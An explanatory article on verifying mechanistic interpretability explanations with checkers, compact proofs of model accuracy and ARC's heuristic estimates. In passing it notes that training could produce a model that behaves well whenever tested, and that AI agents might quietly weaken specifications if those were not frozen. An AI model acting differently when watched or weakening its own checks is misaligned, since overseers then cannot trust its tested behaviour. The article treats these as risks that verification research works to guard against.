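# Trusting the checker when mechanistic explanations are verified automatically

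## What it means for a machine to check an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its behaviour by studying the network's internal parts. A mechanistic explanation describes how those parts produce a behaviour, in words, in mathematics or as a data structure. Until now, people have mostly written these explanations for other people. But a complete explanation of a large network may be too long for anyone to read, so some researchers want a program to check it instead. Confidence in the network would then depend on that program and on what people told it to check.

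### Networks and explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a fixed number (a weight), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A training procedure sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large model, by adjusting them over a great many examples until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Someone can inspect every weight and still have no idea how the model does what it does.

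OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a short example of a mechanistic explanation. The researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each unit with few connections to trace. A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In one of their models, an early layer produces two signals, one that marks any quote and one that separates single from double. A later attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the rest of the model and found that the small circuit could still complete the task. When they deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed.

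That explanation fits in a paragraph because the team made the network sparse and picked an easy behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, expects full explanations of ordinary networks to look nothing like it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation in a formal language that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm, rather than a person, would take it as input and compute some average property of the network, such as how often its outputs are catastrophic. Nobody has shown that large networks need explanations of this size. But if they do, people won't be able to judge whether an explanation is convincing, and something else will have to replace their judgement.

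### Checkers and certificates

A checker is any program that accepts or rejects a claim about a model. People most want a checker to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still reject many true claims, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) explicitly accepts this tradeoff for a set of security tools, on the grounds that rejecting a correct submission reduces coverage but never affects soundness.

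The checker examines a certificate, which is the data it accepts as showing that a claim holds. Philipp's paper gives a small example. Take two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy such conditions, reports that no choice of x and y meets all four. If it had found a choice that worked, anyone could test it, but a report that none exists can't be tested that way. The certificate therefore gives a proof in two steps. If x is false, the first condition makes y true and the second condition then fails, so x must be true. If x is true, the third condition makes y true and the fourth fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search. Solvers are large programs that change quickly and have had soundness bugs, which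 can lead them to report wrong results, whereas a checker for steps like these can be small enough for people to prove it correct.

The same idea appeared earlier in computer security, where Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* proposed that a machine should run an untrusted program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated safety policy. The program's supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, so the receiving machine only has to check it, which is easy.

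The trusted base of a checker is everything that must be correct for an accepted claim to be true. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to build a proof-carrying system with as small a trusted base as they could. They got it under 2,700 lines of code, at a time when comparable systems for running Java programs needed between 50,000 and 200,000. Their base had two parts: the program that checks proofs and the specification, which formally states the property to be checked. The specification has to be right too because, as they write, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." It was the larger part, at 1,865 lines. The safety property itself took up only 105 of those, and more than half described how the processor carries out its instructions, because a theorem about a program running on a chip needs a mathematical model of the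 chip.

### The form of a guarantee

For neural networks the property is usually a level of performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, who proved accuracy bounds for small networks that pick the largest number in a short list, state their guarantees in a form general enough for most claims of this kind:

E[ f(l, M(x)) ] ≥ b, where (l, x) is drawn from D

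In words, the expected score f of model M on inputs drawn from D is at least b.

M is the model, a function that turns an input x into an output M(x). In a proof, M is a mathematical object with definite weights and rules of arithmetic, and somebody has to write it down.

The input distribution D gives the assumed probability of each input x together with its correct answer l. A uniform D makes every input equally likely, which simplifies proofs, but users' inputs rarely follow a uniform distribution.

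The score f compares the model's output with the correct answer and returns a number. For accuracy, f is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. It could also measure rudeness or the risk of a catastrophe if someone can define those formally. A formal definition is trivial for accuracy on a sum but not for a catastrophe.

E stands for the expected value, the average over all inputs, each weighted by its probability under D. A model may therefore fail every time on some rare input and still have a high expected score.

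Finally, b is the number that the checker certifies. It is a lower bound, so the model's real score may be far higher. A bound that is true but too weak to be informative, such as an accuracy of at least 0%, is called vacuous.

The mechanistic explanation is an input to the checker and does not appear in the inequality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the checker in this setting as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound, b. A good explanation lets the program skip work and still return a high b. The program must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation lowers b. A passed check therefore verifies the claim about performance, but it is only indirect evidence for the explanation, because a badly mistaken one would be unlikely to support a tight bound.

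These checks differ in what they return. A proof returns a lower bound on the expected score, which must hold if the trusted base is correct. An estimate returns a best guess at that score, assuming the network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this approach a heuristic explanation. A certified match, such as the one Ladner and Althoff (2026) compute in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, returns a limit on how far a replacement network (a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model) can differ from the original anywhere in a chosen region of inputs.

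### Who supplies what

A sound checker is useful because it rejects any explanation that fails to support the claim, whether it was written by a person, an AI system, or someone trying to deceive the reader.

People who verify software already work this way. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a verification of xv6, a small operating system used in teaching, in which AI agents wrote the proofs. The researchers did not inspect the proofs themselves but relied on Rocq, a proof assistant (software for writing formal proofs that a program can check line by line), to check them. The manual for Lean, another proof assistant, is more cautious. In its section *Validating a Lean Proof*, the Lean Language Reference puts AI-written proofs that no one has reviewed in the same class as malicious ones. It recommends checking such proofs with several independently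 written kernels, the small core programs that decide whether a formal proof is valid.

None of this protects the rest of the guarantee. People write or choose the checker, the mathematical copy M, the score f and the distribution D, and no kernel compares any of them with the world. In the system built by Appel and colleagues, the untrusted party may supply only the proof. The theorem statement and every definition it uses must come from a trusted source, because otherwise an adversary could substitute an irrelevant theorem and prove that. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement. Even the strictest procedure in the manual still assumes that the theorem statement contains no human error. The xv6 theorems likewise depend on Rocq and on the team's model of the hardware.

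AI agents have moved this layer of work without removing it. In Philipp's system, agents write every proof and every line of code, and a person reviews the specifications to check that they match what was intended. Reviewed specifications are then frozen so that the agents working to satisfy them cannot quietly weaken them. Philipp acknowledges that freezing a specification protects it from tampering but does not make it correct. Estimates depend on specifications too. A researcher at ARC lists, among the things the organisation's method still needs, a way to handle real-world input distributions and a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, and says that ARC has spent very little time on either.

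### A toy example: odd or even

An invented network small enough to work through by hand shows what goes wrong when one of these human-supplied parts is faulty. The network takes a whole number n from 0 to 9 and labels it odd or even. It has eight units. Each subtracts a fixed number from n and replaces a negative result with zero. Writing r(z) for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the output is

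s(n) = −½ + r(n) − 2r(n−1) + 2r(n−2) − 2r(n−3) + 2r(n−4) − 2r(n−5) + 2r(n−6) − 2r(n−7)

and the label is "odd" if s(n) is above zero, "even" if not.

In the mechanistic explanation, each unit after the first puts a bend in a line, so the output zigzags between −½ on even numbers and +½ on odd ones. The last bend is at 7, and after that the line keeps falling. The output is −½ at 8, which is correctly labelled "even", but −1½ at 9, which is also labelled "even". Nine of the ten labels are correct.

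To certify this, let M be the formula above, let D give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, let f be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and set b at 0.9. The certificate is a list of the seven bends. The checker compares the list with the weights, works out the ten labels, counts nine correct and accepts. If someone sent in a list with an extra bend at 8, which would have made the network perfect, the checker would find no such bend in the weights and reject it. (With ten inputs a checker could simply run the network ten times and ignore the explanation. That stops being possible when there are too many inputs to run.)

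Now suppose the checker's author mistakenly started the tally of correct answers at one instead of zero. Someone submits a poorer network whose bends stop at 5. It labels eight numbers correctly and gets 7 and 9 wrong, but the tally reaches nine, so the checker accepts the claim of 90% when the true figure is 80%. This is a false certificate, meaning an accepted certificate for a claim that is false of the system in use.

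Even with the checker fixed, a proof about the first network, M, may not hold for the copy people use. M is an exact formula, but the copy on people's phones rounds its output to a whole number to save memory. Computers normally round a half to the nearest even whole number, so +½ and −½ both become 0, which means "even". The deployed copy therefore calls every number even and is right half the time. The theorem about M is still true, but people are running the rounded copy instead. This example exaggerates the size of the effect, but the same gap exists in published work. Gross and colleagues prove their bounds in exact arithmetic, note that their networks run on rounded numbers, and leave the difference to future work.

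A mistake in the score is harder to spot, because every other part can be working properly. Suppose whoever wrote f meant "1 if the label matches the number" but wrote "1 if the output is one of the two permitted labels". Any network that outputs only those labels then scores 100%, including one that answers "even" to everything. The checker accepts a claim that the network scores at least 90%, because the claim is true as written. Formal statements that differ from what their authors meant are called misformalisations, and a proof of one looks the same as a proof of the intended statement.

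Finally, suppose all of that is correct, but users type in numbers from 10 to 99. The line keeps falling after the last bend, so the network always answers "even" and is right on 45 of the 90 numbers. The guarantee doesn't cover these numbers because D gave them no probability. Accuracy would also be 50% if half of all requests were for the number 9 and the rest were spread over the other digits. D includes 9 but gives it a much lower probability.

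## Proofs that bound a model's accuracy

The explanation of the odd-or-even network saved no work. For a larger network, an explanation would have to make the proof take much less computation than trying every input. Gross and colleagues tested whether that is possible on about the simplest task they could use. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough that the team could run them all and compare each proved bound with the model's true accuracy.

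### How the networks find the largest number

The team trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, on 384,000 random sequences, which is under 2.5% of all inputs. On average the networks answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

Each network has a single attention step, which gives each of the four positions a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The network then takes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute and produces 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. Its answer is the number with the highest output score. The project's slides, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, show that for the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the output score is 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

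Most of the mechanism is visible in two 64-by-64 tables, which the researchers get by multiplying the network's weight matrices together. The attention table gives each number's score for every possible last number in the sequence. Its rows are almost identical, so the last number hardly affects the scores. Along each row, the score rises by 1.236 on average each time the number increases by one. After softmax, that makes the weight on a 62 about 3.4 times the weight on a 61, and hundreds of billions of times the weight on a 40.

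The copying table lists how much each number adds to each of the 64 output scores when the network attends to it. Numbers above about 6 add most to their own output scores, usually by a wide margin. So the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable for the smallest seven numbers, but a random sequence of four numbers contains only those about once in 7,000 times.

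Two other parts have little effect. One makes the result depend slightly on the order of the numbers, and the other, the direct path, lets the last number affect the output without going through attention. Setting the effect of order on the attention scores to zero raised average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

### A computation and an argument

Each proof has two components. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that, for every network M′ with this architecture,

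C(M′) ≤ the true accuracy of M′.

A proof that a particular network has an accuracy of at least b consists of Q and a trace, a step-by-step record of running C on that network's weights and getting b. Q covers every possible setting of the weights, so people only have to write it once for each C. The team wrote 102 versions of C and ran them on all 151 networks.

The most obvious C runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. Its Q takes one line, because C computes the accuracy by definition. The team estimates that running this C takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A C that always returns 0 takes almost no computation and is never wrong, but its bound is vacuous. Filan (2025), in *40*, a podcast interview with Gross, discussed the options in between, such as a C that runs half of the inputs, counts the other half as failures and proves an accuracy of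 about 50%. Running more inputs improves the bound at a fixed rate and requires no knowledge of the network's internals. An explanation is useful in a proof only if it achieves the same bound with less computation.

### Assuming the worst

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They take the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, replace their values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and see whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues use a harsher version, which they call pessimal ablation, that substitutes the values that would do the most damage. If the network still answers correctly with those, it must also answer correctly with its real values, so the result is a lower bound on accuracy rather than an estimate.

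Doing this separately for each of the 16.8 million inputs would save no computation, so one check has to cover many inputs. The team's "cubic" proof does this, using computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (here 64).

The model answers wrongly only if the smaller numbers in the sequence, the distractors, push a wrong answer's output score above that of the true maximum. In the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, the distractors are 40, 3 and 0. Attention takes a weighted average, and Q shows that a mixture of different distractors does no more harm than the worst one repeated. C can therefore cover 40, 62, 3, 0 by checking simpler sequences such as 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0. Each contains at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other.

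C also ignores the order of the numbers in each set and assumes the most harmful arrangement. For the small effect of position on the output scores, it assumes that all the attention goes to the most harmful position, even though it calculates attention differently elsewhere in the check. No real input produces this combination, but a network that passes a case at least as bad as every real one also passes the real ones.

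This leaves at most about a million cases, and C looks up most of what it needs for each in precomputed tables. It then adds up how many sequences the successful cases cover and counts all other sequences as failures. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the networks on every sequence, and the bound averages 0.953 across the 151 networks. The 4.6 percentage points between the bound and the networks' actual accuracy come from sequences that the networks get right but C can't certify.

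The proofs reduce computation much more for longer lists. To find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and still gives an average bound of 88.4%. In the interview with Filan, Gross said that this step needs surprisingly little understanding of the network. It is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number and to treat everything else as error.

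### Cheaper proofs, weaker bounds

To run in less than cubic time, C can't go through combinations of three numbers. It works with pairs and takes the worst case over the third number separately. For instance, it finds the most harmful effect that any last number could have through the direct path, then adds that effect to the copying scores for every maximum, even though the worst last number for one maximum may be harmless for another. It also groups all distractors that are well below the maximum and checks only the worst of them. If a distractor is too close to the maximum, C counts the sequence as a failure. The best of these sub-cubic proofs gives an average bound of about 0.70 and takes about 2²¹ operations.

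One algebraic step raises that bound from 0.35 to 0.70. Suppose two components both depend on the maximum. When the maximum is 50, one contributes 0 and the other 10. When the maximum is 51, they contribute 10 and 0. The total is always 10, but if C takes the minimum of each component separately and adds them, it gets 0. So before taking any minimum, C computes one component's average contribution for each maximum and moves it into the other component, which leaves only the small variations around that average to treat separately.

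| What C does | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Checks combinations of three numbers (cubic) | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Checks pairs of numbers (sub-cubic) | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with only the main pattern of the attention table | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, without ever multiplying out the attention table | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
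| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The proof in the last row certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Its weak point is the direct path, which has almost no influence on what the networks do. C approximated the direct path by its main pattern and applied a general-purpose limit to the remainder. That limit was so loose that C couldn't rule out the remainder changing nearly every answer. With a better limit on the remainder, the same approximation gives a bound of 0.633.

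Proofs that take less computation to check rely on more of the explanation, but they give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain in an appendix that the more C relies on a summary of the network, the more missing details it has to treat as worst cases. A fairer test of whether understanding the network improves the bounds keeps the method of proof fixed and varies how well the explanation fits. Among the sub-cubic proofs that reduce the attention table to a single pattern, the bound tends to be tighter for networks whose table is closer to a single pattern. The relationship is moderate. In the clearest case, this measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in the bound.

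### Why small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, each consisting of a main pattern plus small leftovers that look random. In the product, the main pattern has a strength of about 7,800 and the next strongest pattern has a strength of about 13, so multiplying the matrices shows that the leftovers don't matter. The team also tried to show this with less computation by analyzing the four matrices separately. But the resulting worst-case limit on the combined leftovers was orders of magnitude larger than their actual size, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

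The matrices in these networks have an inner width of 32, so each entry in a product of four is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If the terms are about equal in size and have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 181 times as large as a single term. If all the signs agree, it is 32,768 times as large. A proof has to allow for this case unless something rules it out, and the obvious way to rule it out is to check the signs, which amounts to doing the multiplication.

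In a one-layer network, C can multiply the matrices together. Gross told Filan that this would take a manageable amount of computation even in large networks if nothing came between the matrices. But large networks have non-linear steps between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, whose effects depend on the input. This means there is no single product to compute, and going through all the ways the steps could interact takes about as much computation as running the network on every input.

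Most explanations in mechanistic interpretability don't have to deal with this, because they describe what the parts of a network do and ignore what they don't do. Gross compared the difference to explaining how a person grows. Describing the body's growth processes would normally be enough, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. The Max-of-K paper (named for the task of finding the largest of K numbers) speculates that errors of this sort often just happen not to add up, with no short, readable reason why.

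### What a wrong explanation does to the bound

A follow-up study tested what happens when the explanation is poor. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways.

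The checker reads the explanation as a string of symbols and builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. It calculates how far the right answer leads the runner-up in that network, then uses the real weights to bound how much the real network's output scores can differ from the idealised ones. An input counts as correct only if the lead is larger than the possible difference. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network is unlike the real one, so the differences are large and fewer inputs count. The explanation can't raise the accuracy bound above the true accuracy, because the checker bounds the differences itself. A checker that accepted the explanation without testing it would be unsound, since the string could include a false claim of 100% accuracy.

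All 100 networks were perfectly accurate. When Wu and colleagues turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, the bound was 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input, but a bound of 0% for roughly half. They found that many of the networks in that half departed from the explanation in ways they could identify.

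All the 0% bounds are true, so the poor explanation kept the researchers from getting a useful guarantee but didn't mislead them. Wu and colleagues warn that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The earlier explanation did describe real features of the weights. Its bound may have been vacuous because the researchers made more pessimistic assumptions than they needed to when they turned the explanation into a program, a step that has no formal rules.

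Sometimes an explanation is largely right but the bound is still loose. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with a non-linear layer, which the Max-of-K networks lack. The network adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the non-linear layer and what comes out, but they could check the step in between only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each of the layer's 512 units in effect calculates the area of one rectangle under a wavy curve. Together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k is a fixed frequency. The cosine is largest when c is the correct sum.

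Since the slope of that curve never exceeds 2, the curve can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. C can therefore bound the total error in a single pass over the units, without running any inputs. For the four frequencies in the main network, it proves upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. The actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. These figures are for the output of one layer and don't bound the network's accuracy. Some rectangles overshoot the curve while their neighbours undershoot it, so much of the error cancels. Yip and colleagues know this but have no computationally efficient way to calculate how much cancels, so C's bounds allow for less cancellation than there is.

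### Who checks the argument

A bad explanation is harmless only if Q is correct. Suppose that, for some unusual weights, a mixture of distractors could do more harm than the worst one repeated. C would then certify sequences that the network gets wrong, and it could return a number higher than the true accuracy, because of a mistake in an argument that people wrote.

This kind of argument is easy to get wrong. A weighted average is most extreme when all the weight falls on the most extreme value, so a quick and valid proof can assume that all the attention goes to the worst distractor. But this gives a bound of 0%, since a network that ignores the maximum will miss it. The paper needs a more careful argument, because moving a number to a different position can change how much attention all the others receive. The most harmful arrangement therefore isn't always the one that puts the most attention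 on the most harmful number. The paper handles this with a series of lemmas and separate cases.

Running every input needs an enormous C and a one-line Q. Shorter proofs use a much smaller C because Q proves more. Gross and colleagues count only C when they measure a proof's length, on the reasonable grounds that any Q is tiny next to a network's weights. This measure captures computing time but leaves out Q, where a human error could produce a false guarantee.

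The paper prints Q, so readers can follow it. It doesn't print any traces of C, although the team has published its code and a store of generated data. C is a program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, while Q is about the algorithm as the paper describes it. Anyone relying on a bound therefore also has to trust that the program matches the description.

Gross is one of the developers of Rocq, so the team had the expertise to check Q with a proof assistant. As of March 2025 it had not done so. Gross told Filan that Q was "currently on pen and paper", but that a proof assistant could handle it. Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a funding proposal, describes a plan to have AI agents prove results in interpretability theory and to check them in Lean. If carried out, the project could take on arguments such as Q.

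The results provide a partial test. For lists of four numbers, the team knows each network's exact accuracy, so a bound above it would reveal a mistake in Q or the program. The average bounds all lie below the average accuracy. For lists of 20 numbers, the team could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling. That estimate would probably expose a large overstatement, but it could miss a small one or one that occurs only with unusual weights.

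### Whether proofs can reach large networks

ARC funded the Max-of-K study, but it considers formal proofs unworkable for large networks and is developing heuristic explanations instead. The Max-of-K paper responds to such doubts by arguing that weak bounds measure gaps in people's understanding of the network, so better interpretability should lead to better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* uses compact proofs this way, to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

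The follow-up studies partly support this answer. Many of the rearrangement networks that got a bound of 0% did work differently from the explanation, and the loose bound for the clock network reflects a cancellation that nobody can yet explain. The random-looking leftovers are harder to reconcile with it. If they have no structure, there is nothing more to understand about them, and the worst-case bound will stay weak however good the explanation becomes. The Max-of-K paper suggests that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones, which is close to ARC's position.

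By early 2025 Gross was supervising an attempt to apply the method to language models. It used crosscoders, which describe a model's internal activity across all its layers as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The proof would first calculate how well the model would perform if this description were perfect, then bound the description's error. To save work, it would track errors feature by feature instead of input by input. That is valid only if C can also bound how strongly the features affect one another, so C would check them in pairs. Gross expected the bounds to be vacuous in almost any case. The aim was to find which pairs of features added the most error, which would show what the crosscoder's description was missing.

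Gross did not expect useful proofs about the models that companies deploy unless developers train them to be easier to interpret. Gross thought a proof about an ordinary model would have to run it on nearly every input and could merge only a few that are almost the same, such as two sentences that differ only in a capital letter.

Gross saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change the network, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are very high. They could train it to suppress the leftovers that do nothing, and they could arrange its internal signals by a known rule. Signals that point in random directions in a large network hardly interfere with each other, but C would have to compare every pair to confirm this. If a rule fixes the directions, C can work out the interference from the rule. For most high-stakes uses, though, Gross would have an AI system write an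 ordinary program for the job and prove that the program is correct, rather than prove anything about the network.

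## Estimating behaviour without a proof

A proof about the Max-of-K networks has to allow for the worst combination of their random-looking unexplained parts. A person making a good guess would instead assume that these parts mostly cancel. ARC's heuristic explanations are meant to support estimates of this kind. An algorithm would take a network's weights and an explanation, which no person has to read, and estimate an average property such as accuracy, assuming no structure beyond what the explanation describes.

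Mathematicians often reason this way informally. In ARC's example, proving that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros is extremely hard, because a proof would have to exclude every hidden pattern that could make zeros rarer. Treating the digits as random gives one in ten immediately. ARC also tried this on a Max-of-K network. It approximated the errors that the proofs had bounded, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

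### Surprise accounting

If an explanation doesn't have to prove anything, people need another way to judge it. In 2024 ARC proposed adding two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. The first is how surprising the behaviour remains once you have the explanation, and the second is how many arbitrary details the explanation itself contains. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit and a certain event has none.

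ARC's worked example is a small logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. All eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and each half uses seven gates to reduce them to a single output. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and NOT gates scattered along the connections swap TRUE and FALSE. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit always seems to output TRUE.

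Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each combination, so getting TRUE for all 256 carries 256 bits of information.

Now suppose someone points out that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Over 256 combinations that comes to 106.25 bits, and the bit for the gate brings the total to 107.25.

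The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the inputs enter the circuit, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. Further in, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite signals. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between the halves shrinks by about half at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate. This slight tendency to disagree raises the chance that at least one half is TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Stating the pattern takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of connections, and the total barely changes.

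Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so swapping the gates and flipping the inputs makes the bottom half the opposite of the top. One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes seven bits and leaves no remaining surprise.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits left unexplained | Total bits |
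|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the swapped AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

ARC knows there is nothing more to find because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and attaching a negated copy. Nobody knows whether there is more to find in a trained network. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

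Only the last row amounts to a proof. The full explanation depends on the NOT pattern, but that pattern on its own saves less than a tenth of a bit. A search that kept only discoveries with a clear immediate saving could therefore have stopped at 107 bits. This matters because ARC's 2024 plan was to find explanations by gradient descent, which makes many small improvements and is also used to train networks.

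### Matching random sampling

Surprise accounting is a way to grade explanations, but it includes no standard for the estimates they produce. Since 2025 ARC's standard has been that estimates should do at least as well as sampling, which means running the network on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works on any network and requires no understanding of it, but it needs a great many runs to find rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

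ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that understanding never has to do worse than sampling. For every type of network M there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights w there should be an explanation e, not much longer than w, such that

average over c of (G(w, e, c, N) − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of Var[M(c, x)]

for every number of runs N. Here x is a random input, E[M(c, x)] is the network's true average output over x, and Var measures how much the output varies with x. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging N runs, and G may use about as much computing time as N runs would take. The letter c stands for a randomly chosen context, which in effect varies the question. ARC added it because an explanation could otherwise just state the answer. With c, it has to support good answers to a whole range of questions.

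The principle also requires G to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Its working rule is that G must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an explanation suggests only that a network's average output is 0, and G runs the network on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but G must answer 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero for large n, because it has been given no structural reason to extend the result to the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, and G may answer 1 only when it has that explanation.

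The rule looks perverse there but sensible in a number theory example that ARC published in 2026. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts from zero and adjusts only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are unrelated. Mathematicians had proved the first assumption. ARC described the second as unproven, but noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

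The rule is needed for neural networks because training selects weights that look good on the inputs people check, and perhaps weights that fool those people. A model that behaves well whenever someone tests it would pass any check based on samples. ARC also applies the rule to parts of the network, so the estimator may not assume that two units rise and fall together in general just because they do on a hundred samples.

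### Passing statistics from layer to layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, built an estimator that meets this standard for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every unit receives the outputs of the whole previous layer. They estimated the average output over normally distributed inputs without running any input through the network.

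For example, suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. If the inputs are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. A standard formula then gives the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a normal distribution, and they are correlated because they come from units that share inputs. The estimator therefore passes along summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much two units vary together. Cumulants of the third order and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. At each layer the estimator first works out how the weights change the cumulants,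 which takes only multiplication and addition. It then uses an approximate formula for the step that replaces negative values. Tracking higher orders takes more computation and gives a better estimate. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its total is close to normal and the higher-order cumulants are small.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with n units per layer, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, small enough errors, and units that apply a polynomial instead of replacing negative values with zero. It describes the average over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any one network. The method also beat sampling in experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units that do replace negative values with zero, at computing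 budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic as sampling.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. Sampling with N runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of arithmetic, the estimator sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in N. The estimator often took longer to run than sampling, as ARC had made no serious effort to adapt it to the hardware.

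### What replaces soundness

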